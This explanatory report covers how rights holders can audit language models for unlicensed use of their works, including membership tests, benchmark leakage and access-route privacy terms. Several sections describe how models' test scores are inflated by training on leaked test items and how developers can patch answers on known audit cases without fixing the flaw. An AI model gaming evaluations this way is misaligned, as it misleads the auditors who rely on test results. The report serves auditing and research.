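# Auditing Language Models for Content Licensing Without Supplying Training Data

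## What a licensing audit asks and how asking can help the developer

A licensing audit checks whether an AI model or assistant has used someone's works without a licence or outside the terms of one. Rights holders (the publishers, authors and others who can license a work) run these audits themselves or leave them to researchers, journalists and court experts. The developer is the company that trains the model and usually also runs the service being audited.

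In the simplest audit, a publisher pastes a few paragraphs from behind its paywall into a chatbot and asks where they come from. In February 2025 researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center did this on a larger scale for CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave excerpts from ten articles by each of twenty news publishers to eight chatbots with live search and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link, making 1,600 queries in all. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, identified the right article for all ten paywalled excerpts from National Geographic. National Geographic had barred Perplexity's crawler, the program that collects web pages, and had no agreement with the company.

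That result is useful to National Geographic. But every excerpt also went to the company behind the chatbot, which can keep the text and train a later model on it if its terms allow. The researchers could measure the chatbot's answers, but not whether this happened. The loss was probably small, because they had picked passages that a Google search already traced to the source. A publisher who pastes in an unpublished manuscript, or a subscriber archive that no crawler has reached, gives away much more.

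### Training, retrieval and the terms of a licence

An audit can check whether the developer trained a model on a work, whether the assistant retrieves the work (fetches it to answer a user's question), or whether a developer that holds a licence keeps within its limits. People often confuse these questions, and the National Geographic result shows why they should be kept separate. Perplexity searches the live web, so its ten correct answers show that it could find something about those articles that day, but not that anyone trained a model on them. The answers don't prove that a crawler got past the paywall either, because, as CJR acknowledged, other public pages that refer to an article can be enough to identify it.

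The distinction between training on a text and fetching it from the web matters in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2023, and other news publishers have since joined the dispute. Much of it concerns fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. In a brief of 23 October 2026, OpenAI argued that the publishers confuse the training of its models with ChatGPT's separate web-browsing feature, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers contest both practices in their own brief, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, argued that training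 was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. If a court agreed with Wikimedia, an auditor who proved only that a model was trained on a text would not have shown that the developer broke the law.

Whether a developer complies with a licence depends on its terms, and most contracts are private. One might allow an assistant to show extracts with a link but forbid training; another might allow training on an archive up to a certain date. CJR found that ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, although the paper's owner, Hearst, has a content partnership with OpenAI. Perplexity Pro, the paid version, cited copies on other sites for three of ten Texas Tribune articles, despite a partnership with the Tribune. Neither result is necessarily a breach. Mark Howard, the chief operating officer of Time, which has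 deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, told the researchers that the companies had not committed to perfect accuracy. An outside auditor, unlike the publisher, often has to guess what the contract allows.

Copies make all of this harder, because even firm proof that a developer trained on a text doesn't show where the developer got it, or whether somebody along the way had the right to pass it on. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT still cited a USA Today article from Yahoo News, which had republished it. OpenAI (2024) said something similar about training in its public reply to the Times, writing that the articles the Times had got its models to reproduce were years old and had spread across many third-party sites.

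### How a text enters a model and how it shows

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In pre-training, the developer runs it over an enormous collection of writing and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training turn the model into an assistant, using example dialogues, people's ratings of answers and, where the developer's terms allow, users' conversations with earlier models. An article that an auditor pastes into a chat may therefore end up in the training data of a later model. The weights of the model answering the auditor normally stay fixed during the chat.

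A model mostly learns general patterns from its training text, but it sometimes retains enough of a passage to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. OpenAI describes this as a rare failure that is more common when the same content appears many times in the training data. In the October 2026 brief, it reported that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. That figure is much better evidence of how often users come across copied text than of how much a model has retained, since few people use ChatGPT to recover old news articles.

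Training can also leave fainter traces than recitation. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, studied the small models of the time and found that training on a sentence moved its rarer words up the model's ranking of likely continuations. The top-ranked word stayed the same, so a reader of the output would notice nothing. Auditors who can see the model's probabilities look for such traces in the loss, which for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is about 0.7 for a word given a probability of one half, and about 4.6 for a word given one in a hundred. Training on a text tends to lower its loss, and *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to single documents and to whole collections, such as the journals of a scholarly publisher who suspects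 that a developer used them. A low loss alone is weak evidence of training, because predictable prose also has a low loss. Membership tests, which estimate whether a text was in the training data, have to correct for this.

What an auditor can see depends on how they access the model. A consumer app such as ChatGPT surrounds the model with the developer's own instructions, search tools and filters. A programming interface, or API, lets the auditor's software send text to the model more directly, and some APIs return probabilities along with the words. In both cases the model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. Other developers publish the model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. In *RepoMark* (2025), a method for auditing models that write computer code, the code's author can audit a public model, but auditing a closed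 commercial model may require a third party such as a court, which can order the developer to hand over the probabilities.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as testing in which the auditor only sends inputs and reads outputs. The paper covers AI audits in general, but its criticism that a black-box auditor cannot examine the filters separately from the model applies directly to licensing. If a chatbot declines to recite an article, the model may never have memorised it, or it may have memorised all of it while a filter blocks long quotations.

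### Why rights holders audit at all

Developers often don't disclose what they trained on, and the disclosure laws so far don't fully solve this problem. Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that California and the European Union both require summaries of training data. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that California's law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator may learn the source of a dataset and when it was collected but not whether it includes one of their drawings. On 18 November 2026, the AI company xAI asked a federal appeals court to stop California from enforcing the law against it.

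European law has a copyright exception for text and data mining, which might cover model training, but only if the developer had lawful access to the work and the rights holder had not opted out. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer met those conditions.

The sums at stake have grown. The publishers suing OpenAI claim rights in 10.8 million works, and at the start of November 2026 they were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge would decide the main questions without a trial. The US government has taken OpenAI's side, the Associated Press reported in September (*Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). More than 30 local newspaper companies, which own some 400 titles, have also sued OpenAI and Microsoft (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI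 and who's signing latest*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is paying $1.5 billion to settle a case over books in a pirate library. According to the personal site veda.ng, a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the settlement covers about half a million titles. That is roughly $3,000 a title before costs, enough to make an author want to know whether a particular book was among them.

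Developers also license content. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who keeps a running count of public deals, listed 91 in June 2026, 48 of them covering news, in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). By late September his count had reached 99, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Prices vary widely. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed to a five-year, $250 million deal with OpenAI and later one with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, while Tobitt cites a report that the Indian Express Group could get about $3 million a year from OpenAI.

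What the deals cover is also changing. In 2024 a large majority of announced deals included training. Kelly now finds that training is the main focus of 40 to 50 percent of them, and retrieval is catching up. If that continues, more audits will concern what an assistant fetches and shows, and whether it does so on the agreed terms. These figures leave out private deals, however, and a former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 of those for every public one. That is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, an outside auditor who finds a publisher's work in a model can seldom be sure that no licence covers it.

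### The dilemma

*SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for detecting the use of copyrighted datasets, writes the auditor's task as the formula g(x, f(x)) → 0 or 1. Here x is the owner's data, f is the suspect model, and g is the auditor's procedure, which returns 1 if it finds infringement and 0 if it doesn't. The difficulty is that computing f(x) requires feeding the owner's data to the suspect model. If the model runs only on the developer's machines, somebody has to send the data to the developer.

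An auditor cannot test a model without some contact with it, which the developer can usually see. The auditor cannot see what the developer then does with the text. The developer may delete it, keep it in a log for years or train on it, and the auditor will receive the same answer in each case. A rights holder who refuses to test keeps the text safe but learns nothing. Sending less text reduces this risk but makes the result less certain. In Song and Shmatikov's experiments, the audit distinguished users whose writing was in the training data from other users fairly well with a single well-chosen query, and almost perfectly with eight.

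People who write benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models' abilities, ran into this problem earlier, and most of the thinking about it comes from them. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, explains that if a model is available only through an API, its owner sees the test questions, and the tester has to trust the owner not to train on them. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of commercial models, says this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, while the test's makers held back the fully private questions.

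Leaked test material spoils a benchmark writer's measurement. For a publisher, a leak can also hurt sales, because the test material is its product. It also makes the publisher's next audit harder to interpret. If a later model recites the pasted passages, the publisher will struggle to show whether the developer scraped them years ago or got them from the audit itself.

An audit prompt, meaning any text that an auditor sends to a model as part of a test, can give the developer more than the work itself. A prompt that includes an excerpt and asks for its headline, author and date can be used as an exercise in attribution, and an auditor who types back the correct answer supplies the solution. Reports of failure can also help the developer. OpenAI complained in January 2024 that the Times had mentioned seeing its articles reproduced but had "repeatedly refused to share any examples", despite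 OpenAI's commitment to investigate and fix any problem. The offer may well have been sincere, but a developer can stop a model from reciting an article without undoing the training. If OpenAI did that, it would have a better product and the Times would lose evidence. Casper and colleagues warn that in audits generally, developers who know the tests can change a model's output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

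How much this matters depends on the developer. A cooperative developer keeps its promises about submitted text and can account for where that text went. A careless one doesn't intend to train on the auditor's prompts but does so anyway, because a default setting was on or someone added old logs to a dataset. It is hard to rule this out from the developer's paperwork. When the news site Cybernews looked at 500 AI companies in August 2026, 42 percent did not mention training on user data in their privacy policies, and another 21 percent explained it only vaguely (Chen, 2026, *AI Privacy Gap Found in 63% of Free AI Tools Character*).

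A hostile developer looks for audits and interferes with them. It might train on the auditor's passages, patch embarrassing answers, or close the auditor's account. Academic work on copyright auditing often assumes something close to this. Du and colleagues call the suspected developer the adversary and expect it to try to hinder the audit. Terms of service can give such a developer a pretext for acting against the auditor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims New York Times' prompting strategy violates its terms of service*, OpenAI maintained that the Times broke its terms by prompting models with the openings of the newspaper's own articles.

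OpenAI had 24 public licensing agreements by June 2026, more than any other developer in Kelly's count, but it is also the defendant in the largest group of news lawsuits. What an auditor should assume about a developer therefore depends on the auditor's relationship with it and the material at stake. A magazine checking how a licensee displays articles that are already on the open web can plan for a careless developer and accept some risk. A novelist who is in litigation and has an unpublished manuscript to protect should plan for a hostile one, whatever its actual intentions.

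## What audit prompts give away, and the evidence that developers can use it

An audit prompt can give a developer the text of the work, a test item built around it, and a report of what the model got wrong. The developer can use each of these differently. A precaution that protects the text, such as sending only a few words of it, may still give away the test item and the report.

Most of the evidence on what developers can do with material from audit prompts comes from research on benchmarks. That research supports fairly well the claim that test material can help a developer who trains on it. It includes much less evidence on how often developers train on what testers type, and almost none on licensing audits in particular.

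### Text, test items and failure reports

An audit prompt that contains text from a work gives the developer what the rights holder would have sold under a licence. This matters most when the developer doesn't already have a copy.

A test item includes a task and sometimes its answer. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured how much including the answer in training data raises a model's test score. They mixed examples from translation tests into the pre-training data of two models, with one billion and eight billion weights. Some examples contained both the original sentence and its translation, and others only one of the two. The complete pairs raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference version. Examples with only one of the two generally had smaller and less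 consistent effects.

An excerpt followed by its correct headline resembles the complete pair, so auditors who withhold the headlines probably give developers less useful training material. The comparison is loose, however, because BLEU measures how a leak affects a test score, while a publisher also cares about the text itself, whether or not it improves the model.

Developers can use questions to improve a model even without the answers. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model answers each test question 64 times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. The program then rewards the attempts that gave that answer, adjusting the model's weights to make such answers more likely. This raised a seven-billion-weight model's score on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics contest, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. The same model's score on GPQA, a difficult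 science test, fell slightly. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that the technique works well only on the kinds of task the model is already good at, and does little where the model lacks the knowledge.

Training a model on the most common of its 64 guesses at a headline might improve its recall of an article it has partly memorized. But if the model has never seen the article, that guess will usually be wrong, and training on it would reinforce the error. Bare attribution questions are therefore probably most useful to a developer that already had the work.

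Developers can learn what to fix from a formal failure report or from an ordinary correction typed into a chat. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such corrections at Tencent Cloud, where programmers use a model that suggests code as they type. When a programmer rewrites a suggestion, the system waits until the programmer moves on, then records the code left in place, without anyone having to press a feedback button. A second model trims this code to the part that the original suggestion should have contained, and the developers train the first model to produce that part directly. In live use, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent.

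Code completion is a favourable case because programmers check their own work and a correct answer is easy to recognise. But *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports improvements from ordinary conversations, using replies in which people tell a chatbot what it got wrong. An editor who writes "no, that's from our June issue" supplies this kind of correction.

Feedback buttons add a separate risk. A 2025 privacy paper, also titled *Position*, notes that rating a Claude answer with a thumbs up or down added the conversation to Anthropic's data collection even if the user had opted out of training. Under terms like those, an auditor who flags a wrong answer also gives the developer the excerpt in the prompt.

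### What researchers sent to ChatGPT in its first year

The largest count of test material sent to a developer is now dated. It comes from *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed research on ChatGPT from its release in November 2022 to October 2023. The paper introduced the term "indirect data leaking" for test data that reaches a developer because people typed it into the model, not because a crawler scraped it from the web.

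The reviewers collected 255 papers and judged 212 of them relevant. OpenAI at the time reserved the right to train on conversations in the consumer version of ChatGPT but said it did not train on text sent through its API, so the reviewers checked how each of the 212 papers had accessed the model. Ninety had used the web interface, and the reviewers found no sign that any of those researchers had opted out of training. These 90 papers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. For more than half of the datasets, the researchers had sent over 95 percent of the material under test.

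Some researchers gave the model the correct answers, either as examples to imitate or so that it could grade other systems' work. Others built their own datasets and never published them, so OpenAI may have been the only other organisation with a copy. These datasets are the closest match to a publisher's private archive, because OpenAI could not have scraped them from a website.

The 4.7 million figure is an approximate count of what researchers sent, not of what OpenAI trained on. Where a paper didn't mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that the researchers had submitted the whole dataset, which could make the total too high. It could also be too low, because they could not count unpublished experiments and left out text sent through the API before March 2023, although OpenAI's policy then allowed training on it. They cite earlier work in which, after updates, ChatGPT did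 better on benchmarks that researchers had already shown it. But an update changes many things, and the improvement might have had nothing to do with the leaked questions.

The review is better evidence about testers than about OpenAI. Professional language model researchers wrote the relevant papers, and well over a third of those papers used the web version of the model, which allowed training on their prompts. Some researchers used it because it was free, and many continued after the API became available. A publisher's legal department is unlikely to be more careful by default.

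### What test data does for a developer who trains on it

Test questions certainly get into training data by some route. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four openly released base models, which have been pre-trained but have not had the later training that produces an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test and their reference answers. It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85 percent of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. A comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

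The researchers counted only complete matches, and none of the recited questions had appeared in the input. When they marked every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85 to 69, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. Leaked test items had evidently raised its scores considerably. But HumanEval and OpenBookQA have been on the web for years, so scraped copies are enough to explain the recitation, and the paper has no evidence that it came from questions testers typed.

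An experiment closer to the auditor's problem used prompts that people had submitted while testing models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to rank the models, and a developer that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt sent to that model. To find out how useful those prompts were for training, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, fine-tuned three copies of one seven-billion-weight model (that is, trained them further on a smaller, more selective dataset). The training mix contained no Arena data for the first copy, 30 percent for the second and 70 percent for the third.

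They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. A GPT-4o model compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better one. They also used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to check whether the models had improved in general.

| Share of Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
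| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by a relative 112 percent, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Training on the Arena data helped the model with Arena-style prompts but apparently not with much else.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed how broadly this result applies. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with answers judged by a language model, whereas Chatbot Arena collects fresh prompts and human votes. LMArena therefore rejects any claim of a 112 percent gain on Chatbot Arena. The objection is fair, and Singh and colleagues also had a stake in the matter, since several of them worked at Cohere, whose models are in the ranking. But the objection does not undermine the narrower finding about ArenaHard. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still reports a gain of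 up to 112 percent and attributes it to ArenaHard.

The narrower finding is the relevant one for licensing. Auditors tend to repeat the same tests because they want results they can compare from year to year. CJR gave every chatbot it tested the same request. A developer with many such prompts could train a model to do well on that request without making it better at respecting licences.

A developer would need many prompts, though. The training settings that Singh and colleagues report imply that each of their models trained on about 166,000 examples, so even the 30 percent mix contained about 50,000 from the Arena. An audit of 200 prompts would have made up about 0.1 percent of that training. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) also found that a model's gain grew almost in proportion to the amount of test data leaked. Leaking 20 percent of a test set into a model's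 fine-tuning data raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by roughly 0.08 to 0.11.

These experiments all trained directly on the data, but a developer can use it in other ways. Singh and colleagues note that a company can study the prompts it receives to decide which kinds of data to use more of, or base synthetic examples on a few of them. A developer who learned from audit prompts that publishers were testing regional news could collect more of it. A promise not to train on the prompts might not cover this.

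### What a single copy can do

An audit normally supplies one copy of each passage, or a few, so it matters how a model responds to so few copies. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, pre-trained a series of small models, the largest with 344 million weights. They added between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, to the training data. They then asked the models to solve the test set's 5,000 problems, which had appeared in the added copies with written solutions.

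Models that had seen up to about ten copies of the test solved hardly more problems than models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to near the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to those of a model that had never seen the test, so the models had not learned mathematics.

The loss, which measures how well a model predicts a text, responded much sooner. One copy pushed it below the lowest level the researchers estimated that any amount of training on clean data could reach. They made this estimate by fitting a curve to the loss of models of increasing size and extending it indefinitely, so it depends on the curve holding far outside the range they tested. They also acknowledge that the result may conflict with earlier work suggesting that models do not really memorise a text after training on it once.

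If the result holds for larger models, auditors who repeat an audit could mistake a single copy leaked by the first one for evidence of earlier training. This could happen even if the model recited nothing, because many membership tests rely on the loss.

The effect would probably be weaker in a commercial model. One copy of the MATH test set made up about one part in 5,000 of the training data for the largest model in the experiment. An audit of 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) would be one part in 500 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the size Meta used for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh data dilutes the effect of leaked text. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which could partly offset these differences.

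### Estimating the exposure

An auditor has to decide how much to send before knowing any of this for the model in question. A rough sum can help. Exposure is the expected amount of new protected text that an audit puts into a developer's training data:

exposure = N × q × (1 − p)

Here N is the number of distinct protected tokens that the auditor sends to one developer, q is the chance that the prompts enter the training data of a later model, and p is the chance that the work was already in the developer's training data. The formula does not come from a published study, and nobody has tested it. It is meant to make an auditor write down explicit guesses for q and p.

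A publisher that sends 200 non-overlapping passages from behind its paywall, each 150 tokens (about 110 words) long, supplies N = 200 × 150 = 30,000 tokens. If it puts q at 10 percent and p at 50 percent, the exposure is 30,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1,500 tokens, equivalent to ten passages. The table gives the exposure for other values of q and p. All the values of q and p are invented for illustration.

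| Chance that the prompts enter training (q, invented) | Developer probably had the work (p = 0.9, invented) | Even odds (p = 0.5, invented) | Developer probably didn't have it (p = 0.05, invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 150 | 285 |
| 10% | 300 | 1,500 | 2,850 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 7,500 | 14,250 |

Exposure rises from left to right in every row, because a developer that never used the work has the most to gain from receiving it. The publisher loses little if the audit shows that the developer already had the text, but has probably given it something new if the audit clears it. An auditor cannot avoid this risk by testing only the developers most likely to have used the work, since the audit is meant to find out what p is. The risk is a reason to start with passages that have already circulated widely, and to hold back the untouched part of an archive until there are other grounds for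 suspicion.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to the baseline of a membership test. The test needs held-out text, which is comparable text that the auditor knows was not in training, to show what loss to expect on unseen material. By definition, p is zero for held-out text. Suppose the publisher adds a baseline of 200 unpublished passages of the same length. With q at 10 percent and p at 90 percent for the suspect passages, the suspect passages would contribute 300 tokens of exposure and the baseline 3,000, so most of the risk would come from text that the publisher never suspected anyone of taking. Some test designs reduce N for both sets.

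The results are averages, and a publisher should not read them as forecasts. The figure in the bottom right-hand cell is 14,250 tokens, but prompts from one account may well enter training together or not at all, in which case the publisher has roughly even odds of losing nearly everything it sent or losing nothing. A news agency that runs many audits can reasonably plan around the average, but a novelist with one unpublished manuscript should look at the worst case, N.

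The formula also treats q and p as independent, but they may not be. A developer that scraped a paywalled archive may also be more likely to train on whatever its users type. If half of all developers have the work and train on prompts 90 percent of the time, while the other half lack it and train on prompts 10 percent of the time, then q and p both average 0.5 and the formula gives 7,500 tokens for the 200 passages. But only the second half can receive anything new, so the true expected figure is 30,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1,500. To avoid this error, an auditor should set q to the probability that a developer without the work would train on the prompts.

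The exposure calculation covers only one developer. CJR also used 200 excerpts and sent them to eight chatbots. A publisher who did the same with paywalled passages would have to calculate the exposure for each company and add up the results.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for failure reports. An auditor can write "your assistant credits our obituaries to a rival paper" without sending any protected tokens, so the exposure is zero, but the developer still learns what to fix. That may be the purpose of the audit if the developer holds a licence and both sides want the credits to be right. In a dispute, the rights holder may lose evidence as a result. The formula also leaves out the value of a well-made question.

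It also counts each passage once, however often the auditor sends it. An auditor who tries 40 wordings of a question with the same paragraph sends 40 copies of that paragraph, but the count of distinct tokens includes it only once. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, but Balloccu and colleagues point out that test data is harder to recognise when it is cut short, slightly altered or surrounded by instructions.

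The best evidence on repetition comes from material much like a publisher's. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) pre-trained models with one and eight billion weights on data that included inserted passages from books and, as a stand-in for news, from Wikipedia articles on recent events. Each passage was randomly assigned a number of copies, from zero to 256. In the eight-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss on the Wikipedia passages was measurably lower after four copies, while word-for-word recall showed no difference until 16.

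Memorisation grew more slowly with repetition when the researchers trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The smaller model had forgotten passages that appeared only in the first quarter of its training, while passages that appeared only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than those spread over the whole run. Developers often use conversations in the later rounds of training, so a model might retain an owner's text from an audit more strongly than if it had seen the text earlier.

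Those later rounds also use much smaller datasets. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) cites about 31,000 recorded interactions for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Two hundred audit prompts would have been 0.6 percent of that, compared with one part in 500 million of a pre-training corpus. Today's datasets may be far larger. Chen and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards preferred answers, mostly changes how a model responds and leaves few specific facts in it. If so, a leaked passage would be more likely to remain in the model if the developer trained it to predict the passage's words. The formula gives the same exposure for both types of training.

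### The missing number

The auditor can count N exactly and can often make a sensible guess at p from where the work has circulated, but q is the least certain of the three. No published study appears to have measured q for licensing audits, or to have counted how often prompts from any kind of outside test end up in a commercial model's training data.

Chen and colleagues at Google come closest. They note that several major providers promise not to train on business customers' documents, and that outsiders have no technical way to check. In their method, an auditor uploads documents containing a rare trigger and gives good ratings to answers that contain an odd pattern, such as a particular string of emoji. If the developer trains on both the documents and the ratings, the next model should be slightly more likely to produce the pattern when the trigger appears.

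The researchers tested this on 100 models they had trained themselves, half of them in breach of such a promise. On a question-answering task, the method detected 67 percent of the models in breach while wrongly flagging at most 10 percent of the compliant ones. In this test, planted interactions made up 1 percent of the training data, and the researchers had access to the model's probabilities. They call it a feasibility study, and it did not measure how often real companies break such promises.

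Invisible characters can also be used to mark text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* reports detecting fine-tuning on a few tens of marked documents, even when these made up as little as 0.25 percent of the dataset. Again, the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves.

Either technique could in principle be used to estimate q. Somebody would have to send marked prompts to many developers under different terms, wait for their next models and count how many of those models showed the marks. The count would be a lower limit, because a developer that broke its promise might have filtered out the mark or trained on too little of the text for it to show.

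Until someone does this, auditors must choose q by judgement. The access terms are the best guide, but they don't reduce q to zero, because an ordinary API still delivers every prompt to the model's owner in plain text, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out. A publisher that sets q at 1 percent for a developer with good terms should also calculate the exposure at 50 percent, and send the passages only if it could accept that result.

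## Choosing an access route and its terms on training

An auditor can often reach the same model by several routes, and the developer's rights over the prompts differ between them. The main routes are a consumer app with its default settings, the same app with training switched off, an API, a business account, zero data retention and an agreement negotiated for the audit. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. Prompts sent by the later routes in the list are generally less likely to enter training, but those routes are also harder to get. Developers often rewrite their terms, so an auditor should save a dated copy of the terms that apply on the day of the test.

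### Consumer apps

OpenAI turns training on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. It may train on prompts, answers and uploaded files. Its staff and contractors may also read conversations to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review or use. All the leaks that Balloccu and colleagues counted went through the consumer app.

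ChatGPT users can switch on a training exclusion, a promise or setting that keeps submitted text out of training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the setting covers only new conversations, so an auditor who finds it after the first round of tests has not protected that round. For people who use ChatGPT without signing in, OpenAI saves the choice only in the browser they made it in. A signed-out auditor who opens a fresh browser for every test to avoid personalised answers would therefore have to switch training off each time. A temporary chat is simpler for a short test, because OpenAI doesn't train on it as long as nobody later saves it as an ordinary chat.

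Anthropic asks consumer users to choose whether it may train on their chats, according to the consumer version of its *Is my data used for model training?* They can later withdraw permission, but according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, their data stays in training runs already in progress and in models already trained. Excluding chats from training is therefore most effective before the first prompt.

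Google's equivalent is a setting called Keep Activity. When it is on, Google trains on chats in the Gemini app, and human reviewers read some of them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that deleting a chat doesn't delete any copy a reviewer has seen. When the setting is off, Google doesn't train on new chats unless the user submits feedback, though reviewers may still read them to protect Google and its users. Google also reserves the right to anonymise chats and use the resulting data to improve its services, whatever the user's settings.

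That last exception shows a general weakness in using privacy terms to protect a work. Anonymising a chat removes the link to the person who typed it, which is what most users care about, but it leaves the full text of any paywalled article in the chat. OpenAI makes a similar exception for deleted chats that it had already separated from the user's account.

Users with a personal account can opt out of training in Microsoft's Copilot, but Microsoft says it can still use their conversations for "other general product or system improvements". An auditor would want to know whether that includes choosing what other data to collect. Microsoft also has a separate privacy page for the version of the app released on 18 August 2026, so the auditor has to check which version is installed to know which page applies.

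### APIs and business accounts

OpenAI has not trained on data sent to its API since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic has a similar default for its API and business products. Google's terms depend on whether the customer pays. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google uses prompts from the free quota to improve its products and lets reviewers read them. It does not use paying customers' prompts, or let reviewers read them, to improve its products. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the paid terms on data also apply to free use. An auditor who runs a test on the free quota in New York therefore gives Google permission to train on it, while an auditor who runs the same test in Paris does not.

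A developer that doesn't train on prompts may still store them. OpenAI keeps API logs to monitor for abuse, and some features store more. Its evaluation endpoint, an obvious place to run an audit, keeps test data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also invites API customers to share their evaluation data, which it uses to inform later evaluation and training. Sharing is off by default, but an auditor using a colleague's account should check that nobody has turned it on.

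Business accounts offer a chat window on terms closer to those of the API. OpenAI doesn't train by default on conversations in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu. The owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise account can remove the feedback buttons for everyone in the organisation, according to the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* A publisher with a dozen people working on an audit would benefit from using that control.

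If a model is open-weight, as many from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are, an auditor can test it without using the developer's servers. Auditors without suitable hardware can rent the model from a hosting company. The host still receives the text, but the developer under suspicion doesn't. Google, for example, turns off prompt logging by default for the open models it hosts. Both approaches test only the published weights. If the auditor uses the developer's own app or API, the developer's terms apply even though the weights are public.

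Storage times vary much more than the training promises do:

| Service and setting | Usual storage | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, temporary ChatGPT chat | Up to 30 days | As an ordinary chat, if the user saves it |
| OpenAI, API abuse logs | Up to 30 days | If the law or safety requires it |
| Anthropic, Claude app with training on | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Safety scores of flagged chats, up to 7 years |
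| Anthropic, Claude app with training off | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Flagged chats, up to 2 years |
| Google, Gemini app with activity on | 18 months by default | Chats that reviewers read, up to 3 years |
| Google, Gemini app with activity off | 72 hours | Chats collected with feedback, up to 3 years |
| Microsoft, Copilot on a personal account | 18 months, unless the user deletes the history | No separate period given |

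### Zero data retention

Zero data retention should lower the risk more than a training exclusion alone, because a developer can't train by mistake on logs it never kept. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that it does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request and that its staff cannot review them. One exception is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

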